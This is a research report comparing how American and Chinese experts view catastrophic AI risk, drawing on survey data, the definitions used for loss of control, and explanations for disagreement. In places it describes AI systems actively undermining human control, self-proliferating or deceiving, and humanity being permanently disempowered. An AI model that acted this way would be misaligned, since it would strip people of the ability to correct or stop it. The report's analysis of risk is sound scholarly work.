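# American and Chinese experts' views of catastrophic AI risk: where they agree and where they differ

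## What is being compared, and how experts can differ

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to civilisation. The United States and China lead the development of AI, and scientists, policy scholars and company leaders in both countries have publicly warned of this risk. Some leading Western researchers had long voiced this worry, but for years outsiders could not tell whether Chinese scientists shared it. Sheehan (2024) found mounting evidence that they did in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Sheehan regards mutual recognition of a common threat as a precondition for even narrow technical cooperation between the two governments.

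Two people who both fear a catastrophe may still give it very different odds, have different events in mind, or disagree about how much to sacrifice to prevent it. It is also possible for people who seem to disagree to believe the same things.

### The terms

Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk. It is the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people and left the survivors able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential. Researchers often talk of a person's "p(doom)", meaning the probability that person gives to AI causing a catastrophic or existential disaster. People differ on which disasters count, so their estimates are often hard to compare.

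Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as humans across most intellectual tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, which covers all or almost all cognitive tasks. The report reviews the science and had advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that follows once AI systems do most AI research themselves, with each generation speeding up work on the next.

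Loss of control is the hardest of these terms to define. In its plain sense, it means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues add that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Even if it is impossible, humanity would not necessarily go extinct. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that humanity could instead be marginalized indefinitely, which would be an existential outcome under the definition above even if nobody died.

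Writers also differ on how people could lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it, whereas Bengio and colleagues focus their main discussion on the active kind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to shape the world, and argues that writers often assume the first implies the second without explaining how.

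*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected definitions of loss of control and found no consensus on how capable the system must be or whether people could recover. One definition, in a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, includes systems that deviate from rules their operators set. Another, in a statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Shanghai in 2025, refers to systems outside anyone's control that pose catastrophic and existential risks. The study proposes grading events by severity and persistence, from "deviation" (some harm, easily contained) through "bounded" loss of control (great damage, hard but possible to contain) to "strict" loss of control (permanent and as severe as extinction). An American legislator and a Chinese scientist could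 both say they are concerned about loss of control but mean events at opposite ends of that scale. Translation adds to the ambiguity, since the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

### The experts

In this report, "expert" covers several groups. Machine learning researchers build and study AI, though many have never worked on its dangers. Senior scientists who advise governments are a smaller group with more influence. Policy scholars study institutions, law and international relations. Company leaders know their own systems and plans, and have a commercial stake in what governments decide.

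The mix matters because these groups are not equally prominent in the two countries. Sheehan observes that technology executives often dominate the American policy debate, while in China academics fill the government's advisory bodies and business leaders are less able and less eager to shape public argument. Comparing the most prominent voices in each country may therefore mean comparing American chief executives with Chinese professors, and any differences could come from their professions rather than their countries.

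*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) covers an even wider range of people. It gives priority to senior faculty at top universities, people at frontier AI companies, policymakers, and officials likely to advise policymakers. This selection is sensible for finding out what people near power have heard, but it is a poor guide to what ordinary researchers think.

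The labels "Western" and "Asian" are broader than "American" and "Chinese". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, perhaps the two best-known scientists to warn of extinction, work in Toronto and Montréal. Wasil and Durgin include Bengio's testimony to a US Senate committee among their American statements, which is reasonable in a study of what American lawmakers are told but would be misleading in a count of American scientists. Similarly, a figure for Asia may pool China with India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Some experts are also hard to assign to one country because their birthplace, training and workplace differ. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, was born in China, spent thirty years at American universities and returned in 2004 to Tsinghua University in Beijing.

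### Why two groups of experts might seem to differ

If American and Chinese experts still appear to differ after these precautions, the simplest explanation is that they have different empirical beliefs about what AI systems will be able to do, how those systems will behave, or how people will use them. Bengio and colleagues trace expert disagreement about loss of control to these same issues. An empirical difference should persist when the question is precisely defined and shrink when both sides see the same evidence.

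There is some reason to expect differences of this kind. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It sorted their premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, then looked for the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk. Causes accounted for 40.1% of these disagreements, forecasts for 25.7%, current facts for 19.0%, values for 11.1% and definitions for about 4%. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests of one podcast do not represent Chinese and American experts, so this is only a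 starting expectation.

However, an empirical disagreement may survive months of shared reading and discussion, because the evidence that would shrink it may not exist yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 experiment in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong track records, spent eight weeks reading and arguing together. The median worried participant began with a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended at 20%, while the median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Much of their disagreement was about events too far ahead for present evidence to settle. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was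 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Among the test questions due to be answered by 2030, the answer to one of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap.

A terminological difference, by contrast, disappears once someone spells out the scenario. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing for one by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties can still find a sentence, relevant to the original dispute, that they disagree about. If two astronomers agree on everything about Pluto's size and orbit, and cannot state their disagreement without the word "planet", the dispute is probably about the word. For AI, this would mean dropping "loss of control" and asking for the probability that, by 2100, AI systems that nobody can shut down will kill more than a tenth of humanity. Chalmers allows that a dispute can be partly verbal, and that an *agreement*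 can be merely verbal, which is the danger when people from two countries sign the same sentence. He also grants that words sometimes matter in their own right, as when a law depends on them. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that developers should report, so the definition determines who must report what.

Small changes in wording can change an estimate a lot. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one face, two faces known to be blank, and three faces nobody has seen. Someone asked how confident they are that a star will come up could reasonably say one in six, since only one star is certain, but if asked whether a star *could* come up, they could reasonably say four in six, counting the three unseen faces. Estimates in the forecasting experiment also changed with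 the question. When it covered collapses of population or well-being as well as extinction, over a thousand years, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' 30%. But the organisers had changed both the outcome and the deadline, so wording doesn't fully explain the narrower gap, and part of the original gap was a real disagreement about timing.

Experts who agree on the size of a risk can still prefer different policies because their priorities differ. Chinese policy advisers like to repeat a Communist Party phrase that Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Someone could hold that view whatever their estimate of AI risk. Economists have shown that the value placed on growth can greatly affect how much risk is worth taking. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked when a society should go on developing an AI that brings growth but might kill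 everyone. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the gains can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the one before, or less, welfare approaches a ceiling and Jones's model justifies only small risks, even though the AI itself is unchanged.

In the model of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), faster expected growth makes society willing to give up more consumption to remove the threat of extinction, because extinction would destroy a richer future. The people who hope for the most growth will therefore not necessarily accept the most risk.

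All three explanations assume that the answers come from comparable people who say what they think. A fourth possibility is that the difference comes from who was sampled or what they could safely say. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned, so two samples that differ in familiarity could show a gap even if nationality had no effect. Koçak and colleagues warn that the reasoning people express may not match the reasoning that produced their opinion. Employers, investors and governments can all give people reasons to keep quiet. If sampling or self-censorship explains the difference, it should change when researchers sample different people or promise anonymity, even though the question and the evidence stay the same.

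The choice of which statements to collect can just as easily make experts seem to agree. Wasil and Durgin looked for public statements acknowledging extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate over how likely those risks are. Their collection shows that some experts in both countries are worried, but not how common that worry is. Governments can also have mixed motives for endorsing statements about AI risk. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, but Sheehan notes that Beijing also feared exclusion from international governance and had reason to sign whether or not its leaders shared the declaration's concerns.

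### A worked example

Two experts can agree on the facts and definitions and still disagree about whether to pause AI development. For example, A and B might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and agree that a pause would cut it to 4.5%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, the pause is worth 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 units, and an expert should support it if the lost growth is worth less than that. A values the lost growth at 3 units and supports the pause, while B values it at 8 units and opposes it.

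A third expert, C, shares all of A's beliefs and values but uses "risk" to mean only extinction, while A also includes disasters that humanity would survive. Both think the 5% consists of a 1% chance of extinction and a 4% chance of such disasters. For simplicity, either outcome counts as a loss of 1,000 units, and the pause cuts each chance by a tenth. C would say that the risk is 1% and that it doesn't justify a pause, because reducing it by a tenth would save 1 unit and pausing would lose 3.

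Finally, D shares A's definition and values but believes the chance of catastrophe is 2%. The pause still cuts that chance by a tenth, which is worth 2 units, so D also says no.

| Expert | What differs from A | Stated risk | Benefit counted | Cost of pause | Does the risk justify a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 5% | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| B | Value of lost growth | 5% | 5 | 8 | No |
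| C | Meaning of "risk" | 1% | 1 | 3 | No |
| D | Probability | 2% | 2 | 3 | No |

An open letter calling for the pause has only A's signature and doesn't show why the other three didn't sign. Asking for probabilities shows that B's estimate matches A's, but C and D still both seem to think the danger is small. When the question spells out both outcomes, C's estimate rises to 5% and C supports the pause. D stays at 2% and would support the pause only if new evidence pushed that estimate above 3%. No evidence about the probability of catastrophe that A already accepts would change B's mind, but a cheaper pause might.

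A fifth expert, E, could share all of A's numbers and still not have signed the letter, because E's employer opposes the pause or because nobody sent E a copy. An anonymous questionnaire would uncover the first reason, but uncovering the second would require a better sample.

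## International surveys that include Chinese and American researchers

Since 2016, several teams have surveyed AI researchers around the world about how they expect the technology to develop, asking people with Chinese and American backgrounds the same questions. Most of these surveys sample people who publish AI research, which avoids comparing American chief executives with Chinese professors. But the teams were mainly interested in researchers as a whole. Of the surveys below, only the oldest gives separate forecasts for China and the United States. The others group people by continent or report a single figure for everyone.

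### When AI will outperform people

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 people in 2016, and 352 (21%) replied. The main question was when AI would reach "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

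Some respondents gave the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and others gave its chance of arriving within set numbers of years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves within each group. The average reached a 50% chance at 28 years for people who took their first degree in China and at 76 years for those who took it in the United States. The gap between continents was similar, with 30 years for Asia and 74 for North America.

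The gap between Asia and North America is unlikely to be due to chance. In a regression that also controlled for gender, citations, seniority and the form of the question, people who had studied in North America predicted a wait for HLMI nearly three times as long as people who had studied in Asia did. The figure for China alone is less reliable because it probably rests on fewer than 80 people: only 259 people answered the HLMI question, and about 30% of the survey's respondents had studied in Asia.

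The size of the gap also depended heavily on what the team asked about. It was far smaller for particular jobs:

| Years until a 50% chance of automation, 2016 | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 30 | 74 | 44 |
| Every occupation | 104.2 | 168.6 | 64.4 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 | 10.2 |
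| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 |

The two groups agreed almost exactly on truck driving, which for most respondents was the nearest and most concrete of these changes. The Asian-educated group's answers are hard to reconcile with each other. The group expected machines to do every task better than people in 30 years, which would include AI research, yet it put the automation of AI researchers 109 years away. The team randomly assigned the questions about tasks and occupations to different respondents, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly had a large effect. Part of the gap between China and the United States may therefore come from how people interpret a very abstract question.

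Later surveys found a weaker version of the same pattern. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 editions of the same two conferences in 2019. Of these, 524 (20%) replied and 296 gave usable forecasts. The survey's definition of HLMI was less demanding, requiring machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

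Asian-educated respondents again gave shorter timelines than North Americans. Zhang and colleagues report a 49% difference, but the regression coefficient behind it (−0.47 on a logarithmic scale) implies about 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 60%. They also warn that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of variables they tested.

The research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in October 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). It recruited researchers from six publication venues, up from two, and offered each participant $50. It emailed 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. This time, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

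The 44-year gap in 2016 and the 11-year gap in 2023 are not directly comparable. The 2016 figure compares Asia with North America, while the 2023 figure compares Asia with all other regions combined. Europeans' forecasts in 2016 fell between the Asian and North American ones, so including Europeans in the comparison group would have narrowed the gap even if nobody had changed their mind.

All these forecasts also reflect what researchers thought at the time, and opinion can change quickly. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents overall gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. The regional differences may have changed just as quickly.

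### How likely extinction is

Differences over timing don't show whether the groups differ over risk, because people who expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) early may think it safe or dangerous. The 2023 survey asked about extinction directly, using three versions of the question, and no respondent saw more than one.

| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Median | Mean |
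|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Respondents educated in Asia gave a median of 10%, while those educated in North America and Europe gave 5%. Grace and colleagues don't say which version of the question these medians come from, and they give no margin of error.

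On a separate question, the Asian-educated group looked more optimistic. It asked people to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity. The medians were:

| Studied in | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

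(The rows don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

A researcher can become both more hopeful about AI and more worried about extinction by moving probability from "neutral" outcomes to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" ones. In the survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, and 48% of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Respondents educated in Asia were more hopeful than those educated in North America and gave a lower median probability to moderately bad outcomes, but the two groups gave the same median probability to extremely bad ones.

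It is harder to explain why the direct question shows a regional gap in extinction risk while the five-outcome question shows none. The reason may be that only the five-outcome question told people to assume HLMI. Suppose two researchers both think that HLMI, if it arrives, has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and that nothing short of HLMI could. If one is certain that it will arrive and the other thinks there is an even chance, they will answer 10% and 5% when asked about "future AI advances", but both will answer 10% when the question assumes HLMI. Since Asian-educated respondents expected HLMI sooner, they may also have been surer that it would come. The regional gap would then reflect an empirical disagreement about the pace of progress rather than about how dangerous the resulting AI would be. The published results don't test this explanation.

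The question format may also have mattered. Across all respondents, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% when people had to divide 100% among five outcomes, but the mean for extinction or disempowerment was between 14% and 19% when they considered it alone. Dividing 100% among outcomes may have pushed everyone towards similarly low figures and hidden a real regional difference, or considering extinction alone may have exaggerated a small one.

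The difference between medians of 10% and 5% deserves little weight, because people tend to give round numbers and a median can jump when only a few answers change. If 51 people out of 100 answer 5% and the other 49 answer 10%, the median is 5%, but it doubles if two people switch from 5% to 10%. Something similar happened between versions of the extinction question. The share of respondents who answered at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the version, and the median was 10% only where that share passed half. The regional medians show only that at least half of the Asian-educated group answered 10% or more and at least half of the North American group answered 5% or less.

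The wording of the question affected the median as much as region did. An inability to control AI is only one way future AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause should be no more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Yet respondents' estimates for it had a higher median and mean. Given the number of respondents, the difference in means is unlikely to be due to chance. People may find a danger easier to imagine, and so judge it more probable, when the question names a cause.

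Respondents who had thought about the issue a lot gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little, a gap almost as large as the one between regions. The published results don't break answers down by both factors together, so some of the regional gap could exist because respondents in some regions had thought about the issue more.

Researchers educated in Asia had the same median as the North American group on the question that nearly everyone answered, and a higher median on the direct question. The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that they dismissed extinction risk. But the result on the direct question is too sensitive to small changes to show that they were twice as worried.

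### Who counts as Asian

All these regional comparisons group researchers by where they took their first degree. This is convenient because universities and careers pages make the information public, and many people study in the country where they were born. But Zhang and colleagues caution that it can misclassify up to 20% of people when used to identify nationality.

Random misclassification usually makes groups look more alike. If Chinese and American researchers' forecasts differed by ten years on average, but a fifth of the people in each group belonged in the other, the measured gap would be only six years. Such errors therefore can't explain why the surveys found gaps, and the true differences between nationalities could be larger than the measured ones.

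A more serious problem is that the proxy ignores where people work. Someone who studied at Tsinghua and has spent fifteen years at a Californian company counts as Asian. Such moves are common. Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues reported in *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* that half of the US AI workforce, and two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programmes there, were born abroad. Grace and colleagues acknowledged in their 2016 survey that many of their Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia. A difference between people who studied in the two regions could come from their education or upbringing, but it is much weaker evidence about the views of people now working in China, who have different colleagues, employers and political surroundings.

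Grouping China with other Asian countries made little difference to the 2016 forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), since the forecast for China was only two years earlier than the forecast for Asia. The published 2023 results do not allow the same check for extinction risk, because the AI Impacts paper gives no separate estimate for China. AI Impacts did release the anonymised answers. The paper also does not show whether Chinese researchers were more sceptical than Americans about an intelligence explosion, as some prominent Chinese scientists are. It gives only the result for all respondents, whose median view was that the argument for such an explosion had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

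Respondents to these surveys had less reason to hide their views than people making public statements. The 2016 survey was confidential, and the 2023 organisers told respondents they would anonymise the results.

The views of researchers who didn't reply are harder to know. In 2023, researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. When Zhang and colleagues recontacted the 2016 respondents three years later, people with Asian degrees made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who didn't. If researchers who found the topic uninteresting or far-fetched were less likely to reply, the surveys would overstate concern, possibly more for Asia than for North America.

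### What worries researchers most

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% or 10% can still worry more about something else. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers' concerns that a University College London team ran in the summer of 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires. The response rate was 7.6%.

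Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, this one asked people where they worked. Of the 3,765 who answered, 25% (about 940) worked in the United States and 8% (about 300) in China. But the questionnaire was only in English, and everyone invited had published in English. The survey therefore missed anyone in China who had published only in Chinese, and probably under-represented people who read English with difficulty.

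In response to one question, respondents wrote down what worried them most about AI. The team sorted 3,718 answers into categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers were about existential risk.

O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to AI safety's emphasis on long-term, speculative dangers. The figure shows that few researchers put existential risk first, but many more may take it seriously, because each person could name only their greatest worry. A researcher who gave extinction a 10% chance might still have written about misinformation, which was already happening. The team's earlier and fuller report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), also found that researchers thought it more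 important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team defined its categories. "Alignment and control", which covers worries about keeping AI in line with human values or under human control, was a separate category with 4.0% of answers. "Advanced AI" had 2.0%, unspecified safety worries 1.6%, and human disempowerment 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12% of answers, since some answers may fall into more than one category. Not all of these answers describe catastrophes. The 12% also leaves out malicious use, where some answers may describe catastrophes, for example if the writer had biological weapons in mind.

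The paper compares these worries between men and women, between researchers at universities and companies, and between people who think AGI is inevitable and people who don't, but not between countries. Of those who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. If Chinese and American researchers differed in how confidently they expected AGI, this alone could make their worries differ.

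Even a country breakdown would be of little use for comparing concern about existential risk, because only about 126 answers fell into that category. If people working in China chose it as often as everyone else, they would have given about ten of those answers, and a difference of three or four would change their rate by about a third. More common worries, such as malicious use or jobs, would allow a more useful comparison.

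### Whether to ask for probabilities

O’Donovan and her or his colleagues chose an open question partly because they distrust probabilities.

Critics of the 2023 AI Impacts survey argue that it treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction did not let respondents describe risk in their own way. They say such questions hide the uncertainty and diversity of opinion within the field. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

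Grace and colleagues accept part of this criticism in their paper. They describe their respondents as experts in AI with no special skill in forecasting, and warn that small changes in wording produced large changes in the answers. They also cite an extreme case, a Forecasting Research Institute study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when participants first saw the odds of other rare events.

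The researchers who ran the survey defend it by arguing that society has to rely on educated guesses about AI, and that the people who build it are among the best placed to make them. They also looked for signs that the survey had mainly attracted people with strong views. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and just 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

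The critics are right that nobody should treat 5% or 10% as a measurement of the actual danger. Their complaint about diversity is weaker, because the 2023 survey reported a wide spread of answers and also asked about eleven other scenarios. The 2023 and London surveys largely agree on nearer-term dangers. False information ranked highest of these scenarios in the 2023 survey, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the London survey, disinformation was the harm that researchers most often picked from a list.

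Unreliable probabilities are less of a problem for comparing countries than for estimating the risk itself. If a badly worded question leads everyone to double their estimate, the more worried group will still look more worried. But the comparison becomes unreliable if the wording affects the groups differently, for example because people working in a second language interpret "severe disempowerment" differently from native speakers. None of these surveys tested whether the wording had different effects on different groups.

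### An expert panel from 2025

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The study recruited 272 people from 37 countries who worked on AI risk or governance, and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

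If companies and governments carried on as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. It gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to "dangerous capabilities", such as deception, weapons development and self-proliferation, followed by AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. Both estimates fell to about 12% when the panel assumed practical, cost-effective safety measures.

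These estimates are much higher than those from the 2023 survey, but they refer to a much less severe outcome. Harm counted as catastrophic if it met any of several criteria, such as killing more than a million people or causing more than $100 billion in financial losses. A very costly cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone or doing lasting damage to civilisation. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

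The choice of experts probably raised the figures as well. Many of the panellists had built careers on AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own areas of expertise. The study acknowledges that such experts may be more concerned than others.

The panel included few people from China. Europe and North America supplied 79% of its members, leaving about 57 from the rest of the world. Among the 188 named authors, many of whom served as panellists, two list Tsinghua University as their affiliation and three list Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing. Other Chinese experts may have taken part anonymously or listed themselves as independent. As few as 34 people rated some of the risks, and if their regional mix matched that of the whole panel, only about seven of them came from outside Europe and North America. The published estimates pool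 all countries, so they mainly reflect the views of Western specialists. Surveys carried out in China, such as one in 2021 on "strong AI", are a better source for the views of people working there.

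## Surveys carried out in China

Most of the international surveys recorded where researchers had studied, so they provide little evidence about people who live and work in China. Three online surveys covered people inside the country. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, ran two of them with colleagues. The third covered students at two elite universities. None used a random sample of Chinese AI researchers. At first sight, their results conflict. In one, 68% of respondents said that advanced AI posed an existential risk, while in another, AI came last in a ranking of possible causes of human extinction.

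### Strong AI, 2021

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, released by Zeng and Sun in 2023, reports survey answers collected between 18 May and 14 July 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Zeng and Sun used "strong AI" to mean both human-level AI and superintelligence, an idea that few people in China were discussing at the time.

The team posted 13 questions online for anyone to answer and spread the link through WeChat, China's main messaging app, including in groups of friends. Respondents were anonymous and could skip questions. After discarding 17 invalid questionnaires, the team had 1,032 left.

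Only 29% of the report's respondents worked in AI, although the report describes them as mainly students and scholars in AI-related fields. Its own breakdown lists 14.15% as AI scholars and 14.73% as people in AI research and development. Another 27.33% came from other natural sciences, 5.33% from the humanities and social sciences, and 38.47% from other professions.

The group closest to an expert sample is 63 people who held fellowships or similar honours from three Chinese computing and automation societies or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. These organisations helped invite them.

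| Share answering yes | All respondents | Respondents with academic honours |
|---|---|---|
| Does Strong AI pose an existential risk to humans? | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| Should Strong AI be developed? | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Can Strong AI coexist harmoniously with humans? | about 69% | 69.35% |

The honoured group was not clearly more worried than everyone else. Its percentage implies that 44 of its 61 respondents said yes, and the gap would have disappeared if two or three of them had answered differently. Respondents who worked in AI said yes less often than those who didn't, so their figure must be below 68%.

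At least 45% of respondents said both that Strong AI poses an existential risk and that people should develop it, assuming nearly everyone answered both questions. On the same assumption, more than a third said both that it poses an existential risk and that it can live in harmony with humans. These respondents probably meant that extinction was possible, not that it was likely. They could accept the danger and still want the benefits. Most of those who described the benefits mentioned higher productivity and relief from tedious or dangerous work.

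When asked an open question about the risks of Strong AI, respondents most often wrote about problems caused by humans being unable to control it. Some wrote about machines ruling or enslaving people, and others about unemployment and inequality. Members of the honoured group mentioned systems that humans could not constrain and that might compete with people for resources. This concern is loss of control in the literal sense, and respondents in China raised it well before the international debate of 2023.

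Few of the honoured respondents thought this danger was close. They were also asked which animal's level autonomous AI could reach by 2030. Of the 62 who answered, 39 expected it to get no further than a fruit fly's level, and only three expected human level. Recent progress has exceeded most of those forecasts, and the respondents may since have changed their minds about the risk as well.

The most popular single answer among Chinese respondents for when Strong AI would arrive was 2050. Few thought it would never arrive, as 89.08% chose a date up to and including "after 2120". Zeng and Sun also concluded that Chinese respondents expected Strong AI somewhat later than experts elsewhere, because the comparable date in an earlier survey of AI experts was about 2109. This would contradict the shorter Asian timelines in the international surveys. But the 89% is not evidence of a delay, because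 "after 2120" has no upper limit and the figure therefore includes everyone who gave any date.

### The proposed pause, 2023

In late March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Zeng's group asked people across China about the proposal in an anonymous online questionnaire, which had received 566 responses by 4 April. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence published the results in *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023).

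| Response to the proposed pause | Share |
|---|---|
| Support a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% |
| Support a six-month pause on all research into large models | 5.65% |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% |

In total, 33.04% of respondents supported one of the two kinds of pause, slightly more than were against a pause. People who thought a pause would not work belong to neither group, and some of them may have feared AI as much as the supporters did but expected developers to carry on regardless. Respondents who rejected the pause or doubted it would work wrote that truly stopping was impossible, that the benefits of large models outweighed the drawbacks, or that the models were overrated and therefore no great danger. Of these reasons, only the one about benefits clearly involves priorities. Supporters' reasons included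 the opacity of large models, loss of control, misuse and threats to human existence.

People who worked on large models were the most opposed to a pause, with 45.71% against it, though more than 27% supported one of the two versions. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 70 people, so they are weak evidence.

Support for regulation was much higher. Of all respondents, 90.81% said an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large model used in social services. So did 81.43% of large-model practitioners, 93.22% of other AI and machine learning professionals, and 82.66% of those who did not support the pause.

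The question was easy to say yes to because it named no specific rule or drawback. A respondent worried about fraud or privacy could agree as readily as one worried about extinction. Most opponents of the pause did not oppose regulation, but the answers don't measure concern about catastrophic risk.

### Are most Chinese experts negative about large models?

*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) cites Zeng's centre for the claim that most Chinese experts view the development of large language models negatively, and describes such scepticism as the prevailing consensus. The article appeared in *China Brief*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank.

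The survey does not support the claim of a negative majority. Fu dates its publication to 12 March 2023, before the pause letter existed, so the source must be the Strong AI survey, not the pause survey. Zeng and Sun collected their answers in 2021 and asked about Strong AI, not large language models. According to a footnote in the article, the data predate China's first AI chatbot and some experts may have changed their views. But in the survey itself, most respondents wanted people to develop Strong AI, and AI professionals were more favourable than others.

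Zeng's later survey did ask about large models, and its results suggest the opposite. In April 2023, 86.04% of respondents expected continued research on and use of these models to have a positive effect on society, and 84.1% expected a positive effect on themselves. Fu may have taken the 68% who saw an existential risk as opponents of the technology, or relied on written comments from honoured respondents who doubted that existing methods could produce human-level intelligence. The article also quotes prominent Chinese scientists who think large models are overhyped, which is evidence of scepticism but can't show how many experts share it.

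### Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, 2024

In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) reported the views of 1,028 students, about half at Tsinghua University and half at Peking University. They recruited the students between 18 and 20 April 2024 through "Treehole", online forums open only to each university's current students, and paid each participant 3 to 20 yuan.

The respondents were students, not experts. Some will go on to influential careers, and both universities have prominent AI programmes, but the survey was not limited to AI students.

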